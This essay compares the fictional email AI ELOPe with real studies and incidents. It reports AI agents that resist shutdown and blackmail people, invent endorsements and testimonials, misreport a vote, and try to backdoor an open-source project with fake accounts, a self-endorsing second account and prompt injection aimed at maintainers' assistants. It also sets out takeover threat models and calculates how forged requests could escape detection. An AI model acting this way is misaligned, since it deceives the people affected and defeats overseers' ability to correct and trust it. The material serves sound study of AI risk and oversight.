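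The 2026 experiments also give little support to the idea that every group needs its own approach. The researchers divided participants into 49 overlapping groups by politics, personality and other traits, and the AI was significantly more persuasive than the humans in 45 of them. If one style works on nearly everyone, ELOPe could work with far fewer models and servers than Perkins calculated, and would have less reason to go to such lengths to obtain more machines.

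But none of these researchers' tailoring methods gave an AI more than a few opinions and personal details, while ELOPe has years of its recipients' correspondence. That correspondence would help it choose whom to ask and when, even if it didn't improve the wording.

### From 30 to 40 percent

Suppose that 30 percent of ELOPe's requests would succeed as originally written, and that rewriting raises this to 40 percent. That increase of a third would be valuable to a sales department, but 60 of every 100 requests would still fail.

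The size of this gain is plausible, since Jakesch's assistant raised agreement from 35 to 45 percent, although that was an opinion in a survey and not a manager's approval. (The points on Hackenburg's scale measure how strongly people agree on average, so a gain of ten points there would not mean that ten more people in a hundred said yes.)

In the novel, ELOPe succeeds almost every time it matters. That success rate is especially hard to match when a plan needs several approvals. If a plan for an armed robot needs five people to agree, and each agrees independently with a probability of 30 percent, the plan succeeds about once in 400 attempts (0.3⁵). At 40 percent, it succeeds about once in 100. Each person would have to agree about 87 percent of the time to give the plan an even chance.

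ELOPe does better when its requests don't depend on one another. If every successful request brings in 50 servers, it needs 100 successes to get its 5,000 servers. At a 40 percent success rate, that takes about 250 requests, compared with 333 at the original rate. But 150 people would refuse, and they might mention the strange request to the colleague who supposedly sent it.

Asking more people can also help more than improving the wording. If any of three managers could release a set of servers, and each decides independently, asking all three with the original wording gets at least one yes 66 percent of the time. Asking only one of them with the improved wording succeeds 40 percent of the time. ELOPe's control of the mail system lets it approach all three in different colleagues' names, which may help it more than its skill at phrasing.

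### Colleagues, months and borrowed names

Most of these experiments brought strangers together for one or a few short conversations, or had people write a single post. ELOPe has to persuade the same employees for months, in the names of people they know, about work they are responsible for. None of the experiments tested that combination, and it's hard to predict whether it would make persuasion easier or harder.

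A familiar name should make a forged message more persuasive at first. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that their AI's advantage over strangers might not extend to persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts. ELOPe doesn't have to compete with those people because it can write under their names. But someone who has worked with Mitchell for ten years knows what he would never ask for, and may notice a phrase he wouldn't use.

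Regular contact might renew an effect that would otherwise fade, a possibility Hackenburg and colleagues list among the questions for future research. But office employees could also grow tired of the subject or notice that every surprising email benefits the same project.

A full test would require researchers to send employees forged messages from their colleagues for months without telling them, which an ethics board would be very unlikely to approve. A company could run a milder version with volunteers. Software would reword a random selection of their real requests, the senders would approve the new text, and researchers would count how many requests succeeded over half a year. This would test the product that Avogadro thought it was building. It would show little about how long forgeries could go undetected, because the senders would recognize their requests if recipients mentioned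 them.

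## AI agents that were given a mailbox

ELOPe chooses for itself whom to write to and what to ask for, whereas criminals chose the targets in the fraud cases and researchers chose the subject and the listener in the persuasion experiments. An **AI agent**, an AI model that can use tools such as email to pursue a task, can also make these choices itself. Since 2025, agents have threatened a fictional executive, sent unsolicited email to charities and programmers, and tried for more than a day to deceive the person in charge of a real piece of software.

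### Blackmail at a fictional company

In June 2025, the AI company Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study that placed 16 AI models, from Anthropic and its competitors, in simulated companies where they could read the company's email and act without asking anyone. In the best-known scene, a model learns from the mail that it will be shut down at 5 p.m. and that the executive Kyle Johnson is having an affair. In a message that VentureBeat printed, Anthropic's own model, Claude, told Johnson that the board and two people it named would receive detailed proof of the affair unless he canceled the shutdown.

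An earlier version of the scene, with an engineer instead of an executive, had attracted attention when Anthropic described it in the documentation for its Claude 4 models, as the programmer Simon Willison noted. The new study showed that other companies' models also resorted to blackmail. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 96 percent of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 79 percent.

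The models in those runs had two possible reasons to act: they faced a shutdown, and the company's plans conflicted with the goal the researchers had given them. The researchers also tested each reason separately. In one variation, they removed the conflict by telling the models that a newer model with the same objectives would replace them. Models still blackmailed the executive, and some reasoned that self-preservation was critical or that they couldn't trust the replacement. In a different scenario, set at a military contractor, all 16 models leaked confidential documents at least occasionally because the company's new direction conflicted with their goals, even without a threat of replacement.

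ELOPe is in much the same position when Gary Mitchell gives its developers two weeks to reduce its load. The study also makes ELOPe's sudden skill at scheming more believable, because these general-purpose models worked out from the company's email whom to pressure, what he had to hide and how much time was left. Their task was easier than ELOPe's, because the researchers had planted the useful facts in the email, while ELOPe has to pick out Mike Williams from the correspondence of 10,000 employees.

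### What a blackmail victim knows

A blackmailer has to tell the victim what is going on, so Johnson knows who is writing to him, what it wants and what it will do if he refuses. If he gives in, he unwillingly but knowingly keeps an AI running against the company's decision. An employee who releases servers after a forged email from Mitchell does not know that they are helping an AI.

An outside check would expose the forged email, but it wouldn't help Johnson, because the threat and the affair are both real. He can defeat the blackmail only by accepting the embarrassment or by cutting off the model before it can write to anyone. The message gives him a strong new reason to cut it off, since it shows that the model will resort to blackmail. It also gives him a reason to tell nobody. ELOPe gives the helpers it deceives no such reason for silence, so it has to keep them from comparing what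 they've been told.

The study measured how often models sent the threat. It can't show whether such a threat would work, because Johnson is fictional and nobody had to decide whether to obey it.

Claude Sonnet 3.6 came closer to ELOPe's method. Instead of blackmailing Johnson, it emailed his wife, posed as an automated security system and falsely claimed that company policy required it to notify her of misconduct. This is not quite a forged message as defined here, because it isn't in any person's name. Still, Johnson's wife would not have known that the sender was an AI trying to save itself, and she would have unwittingly helped it if she had called her husband away from his desk before five o'clock.

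### How much a staged scene can show

The researchers built the scene to produce blackmail. They put the threat, the deadline and the secret in the same mailbox and gave the model few other ways to prevent the shutdown. In a real office, it might have had a week to argue its case or a sympathetic manager to hear it. The 96 percent rate therefore doesn't measure how often a company's own email agent would blackmail somebody.

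The researchers largely accepted this. They told VentureBeat that they had not seen such behavior in real use, and one of them, Aengus Lynch, said that permission barriers keep most current systems from doing what the models did in the study. The scenes were stress tests of whether there was anything the models would refuse to do under pressure. In the most extreme one, most models canceled an emergency alert and left the executive to die rather than let him replace them. A far-fetched scene can show that a limit is missing, but not how often that will matter.

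A second objection is that the models may have recognized the scenario as fiction and played along. The researchers asked Claude to assess whether the situation was a test. It resorted to blackmail in 55.1 percent of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it concluded that it was a test. If Claude had merely been acting out a story, the difference should have gone the other way. But the researchers sorted the runs by what Claude stated and did not control what it believed, so more careful reasoning in some runs might have led it both to suspect a test and to refrain from blackmail. Either way, an agent may behave better in a company's trial than it does after the company gives it a mailbox.

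Telling the models not to use personal affairs as leverage and not to endanger people cut the blackmail rate from 96 to 37 percent but did not eliminate it. Benjamin Wright, a co-author, called this a failure of training, but he pointed out that the study had deliberately left out other safeguards, such as a person or a second program that reviews what the agent sends. Avogadro also has no such reviewer.

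### Unsolicited email from the AI Village

The AI Village is a public experiment in which the nonprofit Sage gives AI agents their own computers, email accounts and a group chat, and sets them a series of goals. The recipients of the agents' emails are real people, unlike those in Anthropic's scene.

In late 2025, one of the agents' goals was to reduce global poverty as much as possible. Claude Opus 4.1 built an online tool for finding out which benefits you qualify for, and all the Claude agents began promoting it to charities. For another goal, the agents made a daily word puzzle and wrote to games journalists about it. Tekofsky, in *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, reports that four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails in two weeks. They had made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone.

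Only one charity, Heifer International, answered. Two of its representatives wrote separately to two of the agents to turn the tool down. One of these agents, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then told the others that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool, and the claim grew from one email to the next. The agents told charities that Heifer found the tool valuable, that a senior director there had tested it, and eventually that Heifer was deploying it around the world. They sent the journalists invented testimonials from teachers who supposedly used the puzzle in class.

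The agents wrote as themselves, so these messages were not forged. But their claim about Heifer, which had refused them, could give them some of the credibility that a forged message would. A charity that might ignore an unknown AI could pay more attention to a tool that Heifer seemed to trust. However, the charity could have exposed the claim by phoning Heifer, and the agents had no way to answer that call.

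Tekofsky found no sign in the agents' recorded reasoning that they intended to lie. Opus 4.1's notes contained both Heifer's rejection and the claim that Heifer had validated the tool, and the agent never seemed to notice the contradiction. False claims can therefore spread through an agent's mail without a scheme like ELOPe's. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, sent only seven emails, all truthful.

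In an earlier project, the agents were organizing an event, and the people following them urged them to vote on whether OpenAI's o3 should stay in charge. When someone asked for the result, o3 announced one in its own favor without checking the votes. Claude Sonnet 3.7 checked them and found that 9 of the 13 were against o3, and o3 then gave up the position. The false report failed because o3 didn't control the record of the votes, much as ELOPe doesn't control Gene Keyes's printouts.

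On Christmas Day 2025, the project's goal was to do random acts of kindness. Claude Opus 4.5 found the email address of Rob Pike, who helped create the Go programming language, and sent him a long letter thanking him for his work. The sender's name, the signature and a closing notice all made clear that an AI had written it. Pike replied with a furious public post objecting to the money and resources spent on a machine that thanked him for simple software. Willison found in the project's logs that the agent had also thanked two other well-known programmers that morning (*How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, 2025).

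Unlike ELOPe's emails, the email to Pike came openly from an AI and asked him for nothing. Even so, Willison saw comments from readers who mistakenly blamed Anthropic for sending it and were angry at the company. Anthropic had made the model whose name was on the letter but had no part in the project.

The emails achieved very little. The ones about poverty brought two rejections. The agents' first goal had been to raise money for charity. Hawking notes in *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent's Unsolicited 'Act of Kindness'* that they had raised $1,984 by late September, and that the total did not seem to have risen since. The letter to Pike mostly led to restrictions on the agents. Adam Binksmith, who runs Sage, said his team had told them to stop sending unsolicited email. Willison wondered at first why the team hadn't disabled the accounts, then realized that an agent with a web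 browser could sign up for free email elsewhere. Seven months later, an agent in a British government test created the accounts it needed.

### The maintainer who refused

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can break into computers. It gives an agent a simulated network and a task, such as finding a protected piece of data. In July 2026, AISI ran such an exercise 122 times with seven models. To find the limits of their abilities, it gave them open internet access and switched off their developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

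Most of the 19 came from one Mythos 5 agent. While searching the internet for anything connected to its task, it found an unrelated public software project and mistook it for part of the exercise. It tried to add harmful code to the project. Like ELOPe, it needed a person's approval, in this case from a maintainer, who decides which changes from outsiders to accept.

The agent opened an account and submitted its change as a crash fix, including a genuine repair as cover. It wrote that it had quickly reviewed the change itself and believed it was ready. It also emailed both project maintainers under invented names and sent them five file transfers, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). Two carried harmful code, and the other three contained arguments for accepting the change. Thubron's *Anthropic AI went rogue during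 a cyber test* adds that the agent signed one bug report in Danish to seem more convincing to a Danish-speaking maintainer.

Another user of the site then publicly warned that the change contained malware. The agent denied it and replied that the warning wasn't fair (Constantin, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*). It also rewrote the history of its changes to remove the evidence. It then used a second account to post that someone had reviewed the code and found no malware, and the first account thanked the second for its "independent verification." According to a summary of the agent's reasoning in AISI's technical report, excerpted by Willison (2026), the agent planned to wait a few minutes before posting the endorsement so that it would look like independent feedback.

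The maintainer rejected the change anyway. By then the agent had been at it for about 34 hours.

These messages hid the agent's identity more thoroughly than anything in the other two cases, and recipients had no reason to suspect an AI wrote them. Most of the messages were not strictly forged, though, because the senders were invented people. The agent worked more like Vinge's Mailman than like ELOPe, which would have written to one maintainer as the other. An endorsement from a partner of several years would have been much harder to dismiss than one from a stranger with a brand-new account.

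The second account serves the same purpose as the contact person in Hertling's vacation example, except that the contact person is a real colleague who believes what he says. The agent had to write for both accounts itself, and it did so on a public page where readers could see them agree with each other within minutes.

A check on the code, rather than on the sender, stopped the agent. A reader of the project could open the proposed change and see what it would do, whoever had submitted it. Office requests rarely allow this. An email asking for 50 servers to go to another project looks harmless, and the only thing wrong with it is that the manager never wrote it. The public page also helped, because the agent could argue with the warning there but couldn't delete it. ELOPe would have intercepted the warning before the maintainer read it.

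AISI found no resulting harm, but it concluded that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. The agent's one small success came through the user whose warning exposed it. This user had found a suspicious script that the agent had planted and ran it in an isolated environment to see what it did, unwittingly giving the agent brief access to that environment.

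The agent also tried to get help from other AIs by hiding instructions in a bug report. The instructions were meant for the AI assistants that many programmers use to sort such reports. If a maintainer's assistant had followed them, the maintainer would have helped the agent without reading anything it wrote. Another Mythos 5 agent left public notes offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, and some of those agents found and used an account it had left behind. In an office where AI assistants read the mail first, a system like ELOPe might not need to persuade the employees.

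In other incidents of 2026, including several that Anthropic has analyzed, agents reached outside systems without persuading anyone.

### Whether the agent knew that people were real

AISI could not say at first whether Mythos 5 had understood that it was deceiving real people, since the model's reasoning contained evidence for both possibilities. Whether it understood affects the comparison with ELOPe, because an agent that mistakes a maintainer for a character in a game has made a factual error, and better information should stop it.

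Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested this at AISI by replaying the incident in a simulation. On long tasks, an agent regularly summarizes its earlier work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted its harmful code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Then they either let Mythos 5 continue or asked it about the maintainer.

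After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. When left to continue, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. The researchers then added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Better information changed Mythos 5's statements much more than its actions. The researchers call this a form of motivated reasoning, in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue the task. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI assistant, although a human who uses an assistant would have the same file. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If ELOPe were like this, asking it whether a forged order was acceptable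 would be a poor check, because it could answer no and send the order anyway.

Anthropic ran its own replays and got a similar result. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of runs that started from one point in the record, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models.

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated hacking exercises to see how far eight recent models would go against outsiders. The stages included creating a fake identity and influencing a human reviewer. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver harmful code, and the main reason stated in its reasoning when it stopped before that point.

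| Model | Tried to deliver harmful code | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
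| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because a model that stops at an obstacle may continue when there isn't one. Anthropic's newer models had lower rates than Mythos 5, but they also raised the possibility that they were being tested much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 percent of its runs. The results therefore don't show whether the newer models behave better or are better at recognizing a test. Claude's rates of 55.1 and 6.5 percent were hard to interpret for the same reason a year earlier. GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret for a different reason. In 89 percent of its runs, it stated that its tool results were made up, so it may have assumed that nobody could get hurt.

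### Given goals and unexpected methods

In all three cases, people supplied the goal, as Ryan does with his directive in the novel. Sage told its agents to reduce poverty, and AISI told its agents to get through a simulated network. Nobody told them to invent endorsements or fake reviewers. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior," presumably after the genies in stories who grant a wish in a way the wisher never intended.

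AISI's own mistakes contributed to the agents' behavior. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task by the permitted route, and AISI had not told it to leave outsiders alone. But some agents targeted outsiders even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly, so the faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation.

Anthropic's study comes closest to showing a goal that nobody supplied. Any program with a goal, like ELOPe, has a reason to resist being shut down. That reason disappears if its replacement will pursue the same goal, yet models in the study still resorted to blackmail in that situation. Some distrusted the replacement, so they might still have been protecting the goal. Others appealed to self-preservation and seem to have been protecting themselves, or imitating the many stories in which a machine protects itself.

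The AISI agent's task would have ended once it found the protected data, and it would no longer have needed the maintainer, but Ryan's goal for ELOPe has no end point.

ELOPe would also be harder to catch. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, a program that Anthropic uses to review its models' activity would probably have missed Mythos 5's behavior in one of the company's own incidents, because the model's reasoning made its actions look legitimate. AISI's agents began contacting outsiders on July 25. Although the agent's messages to the maintainer had been on a public page, the institute noticed on July 28 because its security team saw data leaving through a network that hides where traffic comes from.

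## Arguments over whether unwitting help is enough

The agents of 2025 and 2026 gained very little from the people they wrote to. Writers who fear an AI takeover usually have a more capable system in mind, and most assume it would find people to help it. They seldom discuss whether those people would have to know what they were helping.

### One pair of hands

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known version of the argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He lists social manipulation among six skills that would help an AI take control of the world. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a guide for an online reading group, an AI could use this skill to escape human control, get support and encourage the courses of action it wants. Bostrom calls a skill a superpower only if it substantially exceeds what the rest of civilization can do together. The AI in Hackenburg's experiments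 fell far short of this, since it did no better than practiced debaters once it had to write at their length and speed.

Bostrom borrows an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about AI takeover. An AI works out which proteins would assemble themselves into tiny machines. It emails the DNA sequences to laboratories that make DNA to order, then finds someone on the internet to mix the vials that arrive. It could pay, blackmail or fool this person. Bostrom concludes that one pliable accomplice would probably be enough to complete the AI's secret preparations.

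Almost nobody in this example needs to know who they are working for. The laboratories fill an order for a customer, and the man with the vials may think he is earning a fee from an eccentric researcher. Even if he suspects something illegal, he is an unwitting helper as long as he believes his employer is human. But the science is the difficult part, so the example shows only that an AI that had already mastered it would need very little help.

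The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubts that greater intelligence brings a matching increase in power. In a review quoted in the reading guide, he points out that brains grew much more before humans appeared than afterward, without giving any animal power comparable to ours. He asks whether a supercomputer might be to us as an elephant is to a mouse. By the same reasoning, ELOPe could be far cleverer than Gary Mitchell and still lack the authority to sign a contract.

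Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. They think we can predict this without knowing how it would do so, just as an amateur can expect to lose to a top chess program without foreseeing its moves. On this view, deceiving people is one of many methods the AI might use, so evidence that clerks would refuse to help would do little to change this conclusion.

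### A workforce that can rent its own servers

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, tries to show that AIs could defeat humanity even without superhuman skill. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), he imagines AIs that are no cleverer than people but can do anything a person can do working remotely from a computer. He estimates that the company that trained the first one could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each, more than a thousand times Google's workforce. He assumes for the sake of argument that the AIs want to overthrow humanity and coordinate with one another.

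People could still switch off the AIs' servers, so the AIs would need hidden ones. Karnofsky suggests that the AIs could recruit humans through manipulation, deception, threats or genuine promises of better treatment once AIs are in charge. These people would rent servers and buy property, which would make the operation hard for the authorities to detect.

Someone who accepts an AI's promise is knowingly helping it, while someone who is deceived may not know an AI is involved. Karnofsky doesn't separate the two, and at one point describes AIs working with "(unwitting, or allied) humans" to manufacture robots that the AIs can later take over. He doesn't claim, then, that deceived people alone would be enough.

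Two of his methods come closer to that claim. An AI could rent servers by impersonating a customer, since customers rarely have to appear in person. AIs that already work for a company could also exploit holes in its security to use its machines for themselves while appearing to earn it money. The technicians who kept those machines running would be helping the AIs without receiving any message from them. ELOPe has a harder task because everyone at Avogadro can see that the servers have moved, so it has to give a reason.

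### What an organization can refuse

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are much less worried about manipulation. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. They object to experiments in which people give up nothing, or only a small bonus that they might have donated to charity anyway. The 2026 donation experiment has the same limitation, because participants could lose at most £1.

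Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction could be right and still not protect Avogadro. A clerk who releases 50 servers gives up nothing of her own, and defying a vice president would be riskier for her. The AI doesn't have to persuade her to act against her interests, because its forged message misleads her about who is asking. If the prediction is right, people who knew they were helping an AI would be harder to recruit, since they would have to accept the danger of doing so.

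The two authors have a stronger argument about power. They accept that AI will keep getting more capable, and want to prevent capable systems from acquiring much power. They count on the checks that institutions already apply to important decisions, such as financial controls. They also recommend automatic shutoffs, actions that people can reverse, and the security rule of least privilege, which gives each user or program only the access it needs. Least privilege would have limited ELOPe most, because a writing assistant has to see the draft but doesn't need permission to change the message after the sender presses send.

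Narayanan and Kapoor add that organizations test a system on less critical work before trusting it with consequential decisions, and that a program that takes its instructions too literally would fail these tests. ELOPe would probably have passed, since its trial went well and Ryan gave it the dangerous goal afterward. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, disputes a broader claim in their essay that controls can reduce the risk sufficiently even if the AI's own aims are bad.

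To make large gains, the AI also needs employees to defend its requests in meetings. A vice president who asks for 5,000 servers will have to tell the other executives what they are for, and ELOPe can't attend in his place. If ELOPe forged the request in his name, he would find out then. One participant in the reading group worried about an AI that makes trillions by trading shares. Another replied that the world would sooner close the electronic markets and make buyers sign paperwork on the trading floor. Avogadro could similarly require a manager's signature on paper for every transfer after one bad forgery.

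But the person who defends a request may also have been deceived. Sean Leonov, the founder who likes ELOPe, could read forged reports of a successful trial and sincerely argue for more servers. The meeting would then protect the company only if someone present had seen the real results.

### Two hundred requests

The argument about checks depends partly on how many requests an AI has to make. Suppose that each request has a chance *q* of exposing the whole scheme, and that the requests are independent. The chance that *N* requests all pass without exposure is then

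(1 − *q*)^*N*.

A risk that hardly matters for one email becomes serious over a campaign. If *q* is 1 percent, 50 requests all pass about 61 percent of the time, but 200 requests all pass only about 13 percent of the time.

One percent may be too high for *q*. If employees check 5 percent of requests and one check in ten leads to exposure, *q* is 0.5 percent. ELOPe would then have about a 37 percent chance of making 200 requests without being exposed, and about a 29 percent chance of making the 250 it might need to get its servers. Nobody has measured these rates, so the results only show how the risk accumulates.

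Checks aren't independent, because a company tends to handle all its requests in the same way. Suppose that nine companies in ten never look into internal requests, while in the tenth each request has a 5 percent chance of exposing the scheme. The average chance per request is still 0.5 percent. An AI that sends 200 requests will almost certainly be exposed in the tenth company, but it faces no risk in the other nine. In a randomly chosen company it therefore escapes exposure about 90 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent if the checks were independent.

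Suspicion can also spread within a company. If talk about the first hundred requests doubles *q* from 0.5 to 1 percent for the second hundred, the chance that all 200 pass falls from 37 to 22 percent.

An AI that reads the mail can also choose whom to ask. Suppose one employee in five checks 21 percent of requests and the rest check 1 percent, for an average of 5 percent. If the AI avoids the careful fifth, the chance that any one request is caught (*q*) drops to 0.1 percent, and all 200 requests pass about 82 percent of the time. Companies can counter this by giving careful people the jobs that an AI can't avoid. For example, ELOPe can avoid a fussy engineer but needs the finance department to make a large purchase.

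The formula covers only the moment when someone receives a request, but ELOPe's forgeries can still be discovered later. Suppose all 200 requests have succeeded, and each has a 0.1 percent chance per month of being discovered because two colleagues compare notes. The chance that all of them stay hidden is about 82 percent for one month but only 9 percent for a year. An investigator who finds one false approval can also review all the others that helped the same project.

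The AI is more likely to stay hidden if its early gains reduce the number of requests it has to make later. If the first 50 requests bring in enough software and computing power to make the other 150 unnecessary, it stays hidden about 78 percent of the time at a *q* of 0.5 percent. Karnofsky makes a similar assumption when he suggests that a relatively modest amount of property, safe from shutdown, could be enough for his AIs to build on. Bostrom's example requires even less human help, with a few orders to laboratories and one man with some vials.

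Making fewer requests doesn't help much if one of them is bizarre. A request with a 50 percent chance of exposing the scheme is as dangerous as about 138 ordinary requests that each have a 0.5 percent chance. An order for an armed robot could easily be that risky. An AI that relies on deceived people therefore does best with a short series of ordinary requests, and it is not obvious that these can bring it lasting power.

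### Influence that people hand over

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a loss of human influence that doesn't require AI to deceive anyone. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to let AI make more decisions about hiring, investment and suppliers because it will make those decisions faster and better. A company that insisted on strict human oversight would be at a disadvantage against competitors that did not. Humans could lose their influence this way without "a deliberate scheme or power-grab" by AI systems, even while each system does what its owner asked.

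Kulveit and colleagues think that people influence institutions less through votes and purchases than through being needed. A government needs taxpayers to fund it and soldiers to obey its orders, so it can't ignore them entirely. If machines do the work and guard the buildings, people can't achieve much by refusing to cooperate. The clerk at Avogadro could have stopped ELOPe if she had known about it, but in the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, she no longer has the job that let her do so.

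Some argue that even if people noticed, governments and voters would find it harder to resist because companies earning money from AI would spend some of that money on influencing laws and public opinion.

If Avogadro worked like this, a program might be in charge of allocating servers because it did the job better than a committee. It could give itself 5,000 machines in an afternoon without forging anything. An employee who phoned Mitchell to check would learn that the program was allowed to decide.

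Mitchell knows that an AI is making the decision, so he is not an unwitting helper here. He is hardly a knowing collaborator either, since he thinks he is only saving the company money. Most people in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario also fall between the two definitions. An AI could therefore gain influence without knowing collaborators even if everyone knew exactly which decisions it was making.

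Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such accounts leave out resistance. In the scenario, he argues, feedback always makes matters worse and society slides toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects people to respond to what they believe AI is doing, whether or not they are right, much as customers can ruin a sound bank by believing it is about to fail.

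Jedlička's objection is strongest where the change is visible. Employees who lose their jobs to a program know what replaced them, and they can strike, sue or vote. Avogadro's staff can't organize against ELOPe because they don't know about it. An AI that acts openly may therefore gain influence more easily but have more trouble keeping it. Kulveit and colleagues also propose using this openness to track what share of major corporate decisions AI makes and how much money it spends without supervision. A company could hardly report either figure for a program it didn't know was acting.

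Narayanan may expect a similar amount of delegation. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an interview in which he seems to foresee chief executives leaving most or all big decisions to AI. If that second-hand account is accurate, he differs from Kulveit and colleagues mainly over whether the executives would stay in control. He and Kapoor expect companies to keep AI under control because poorly controlled systems would make too many mistakes to be worth using. Kulveit and colleagues expect the companies that supervise AI most closely to lose out to competitors. Both could be right at different times, if close supervision helps companies while AI makes frequent mistakes and puts them at a disadvantage once mistakes are rare.

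### When software writes the request

ELOPe benefits from people in the office assuming that an email from Mitchell contains Mitchell's words. If everyone expects software to write the mail, a strange phrase no longer raises suspicion, because the recipient will blame the software. If this halved the number of checks, *q* would fall from 0.5 to 0.25 percent, and all 200 requests would pass about 61 percent of the time instead of 37.

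The same expectation could make a company safer if the company stopped treating an email as proof of what its named sender wanted, and employees ignored any request that Mitchell hadn't also approved in a separate system.

Phoning Mitchell to check a request may become less useful too. In the novel, a call would expose the forgery, because Mitchell knows what he has written. But if he had an AI agent that sent dozens of routine requests a day on his behalf, a clerk might call to ask whether he wanted 50 servers moved. He wouldn't remember the request, but he wouldn't remember most of his agent's other requests either, so he would say it was probably fine. He could give a useful answer only if his agent kept a record of its requests that ELOPe couldn't alter.

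### When software approves it

Companies may also let agents approve requests. An agent doesn't get bored or worry about annoying a vice president, so it could check every transfer. If it did, and one check in ten still exposed the scheme, *q* would be 10 percent. Only about 12 percent of schemes would survive 20 requests, and almost none would survive 200. An agent that saw requests from every department could also notice that they all helped one project, as Gene Keyes does, but it wouldn't have to wait for the holidays.

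However, this calculation treats each check as an independent chance of discovery. A company would probably use copies of one model to approve its requests, and a forged order that gets past one copy is likely to get past the others. If ELOPe could obtain the same model, it could practice on it until it found wording that worked. Practicing on a finance manager would be riskier, because she might remember the attempts. If the copies all miss the same forgeries, sending 200 requests might carry little more risk of discovery than sending one.

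Requiring a person's final approval doesn't necessarily solve this. Narayanan and Kapoor write that if a human has to approve every action, they tend to become a rubber stamp, or the company loses out to a less careful competitor. They prefer audits, AI judges that assess proposed actions, and simpler, more reliable systems that supervise the more capable ones. Those systems could pass uncertain or risky cases to a person, who would then have few enough to read properly.

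Kulveit and colleagues are less confident, because AI decisions may become too complex for people to review without more AI. The problem would be worse if the AIs coordinate, as Karnofsky assumes, because the agent approving a request might be cooperating with ELOPe. ELOPe would then not need to deceive any employee, and no employee would see the request.

Even an honest and capable agent needs something to check the request against. If the agent looks for confirmation in Mitchell's mail, where ELOPe can write anything, it will approve the forged order no matter how carefully it reads.
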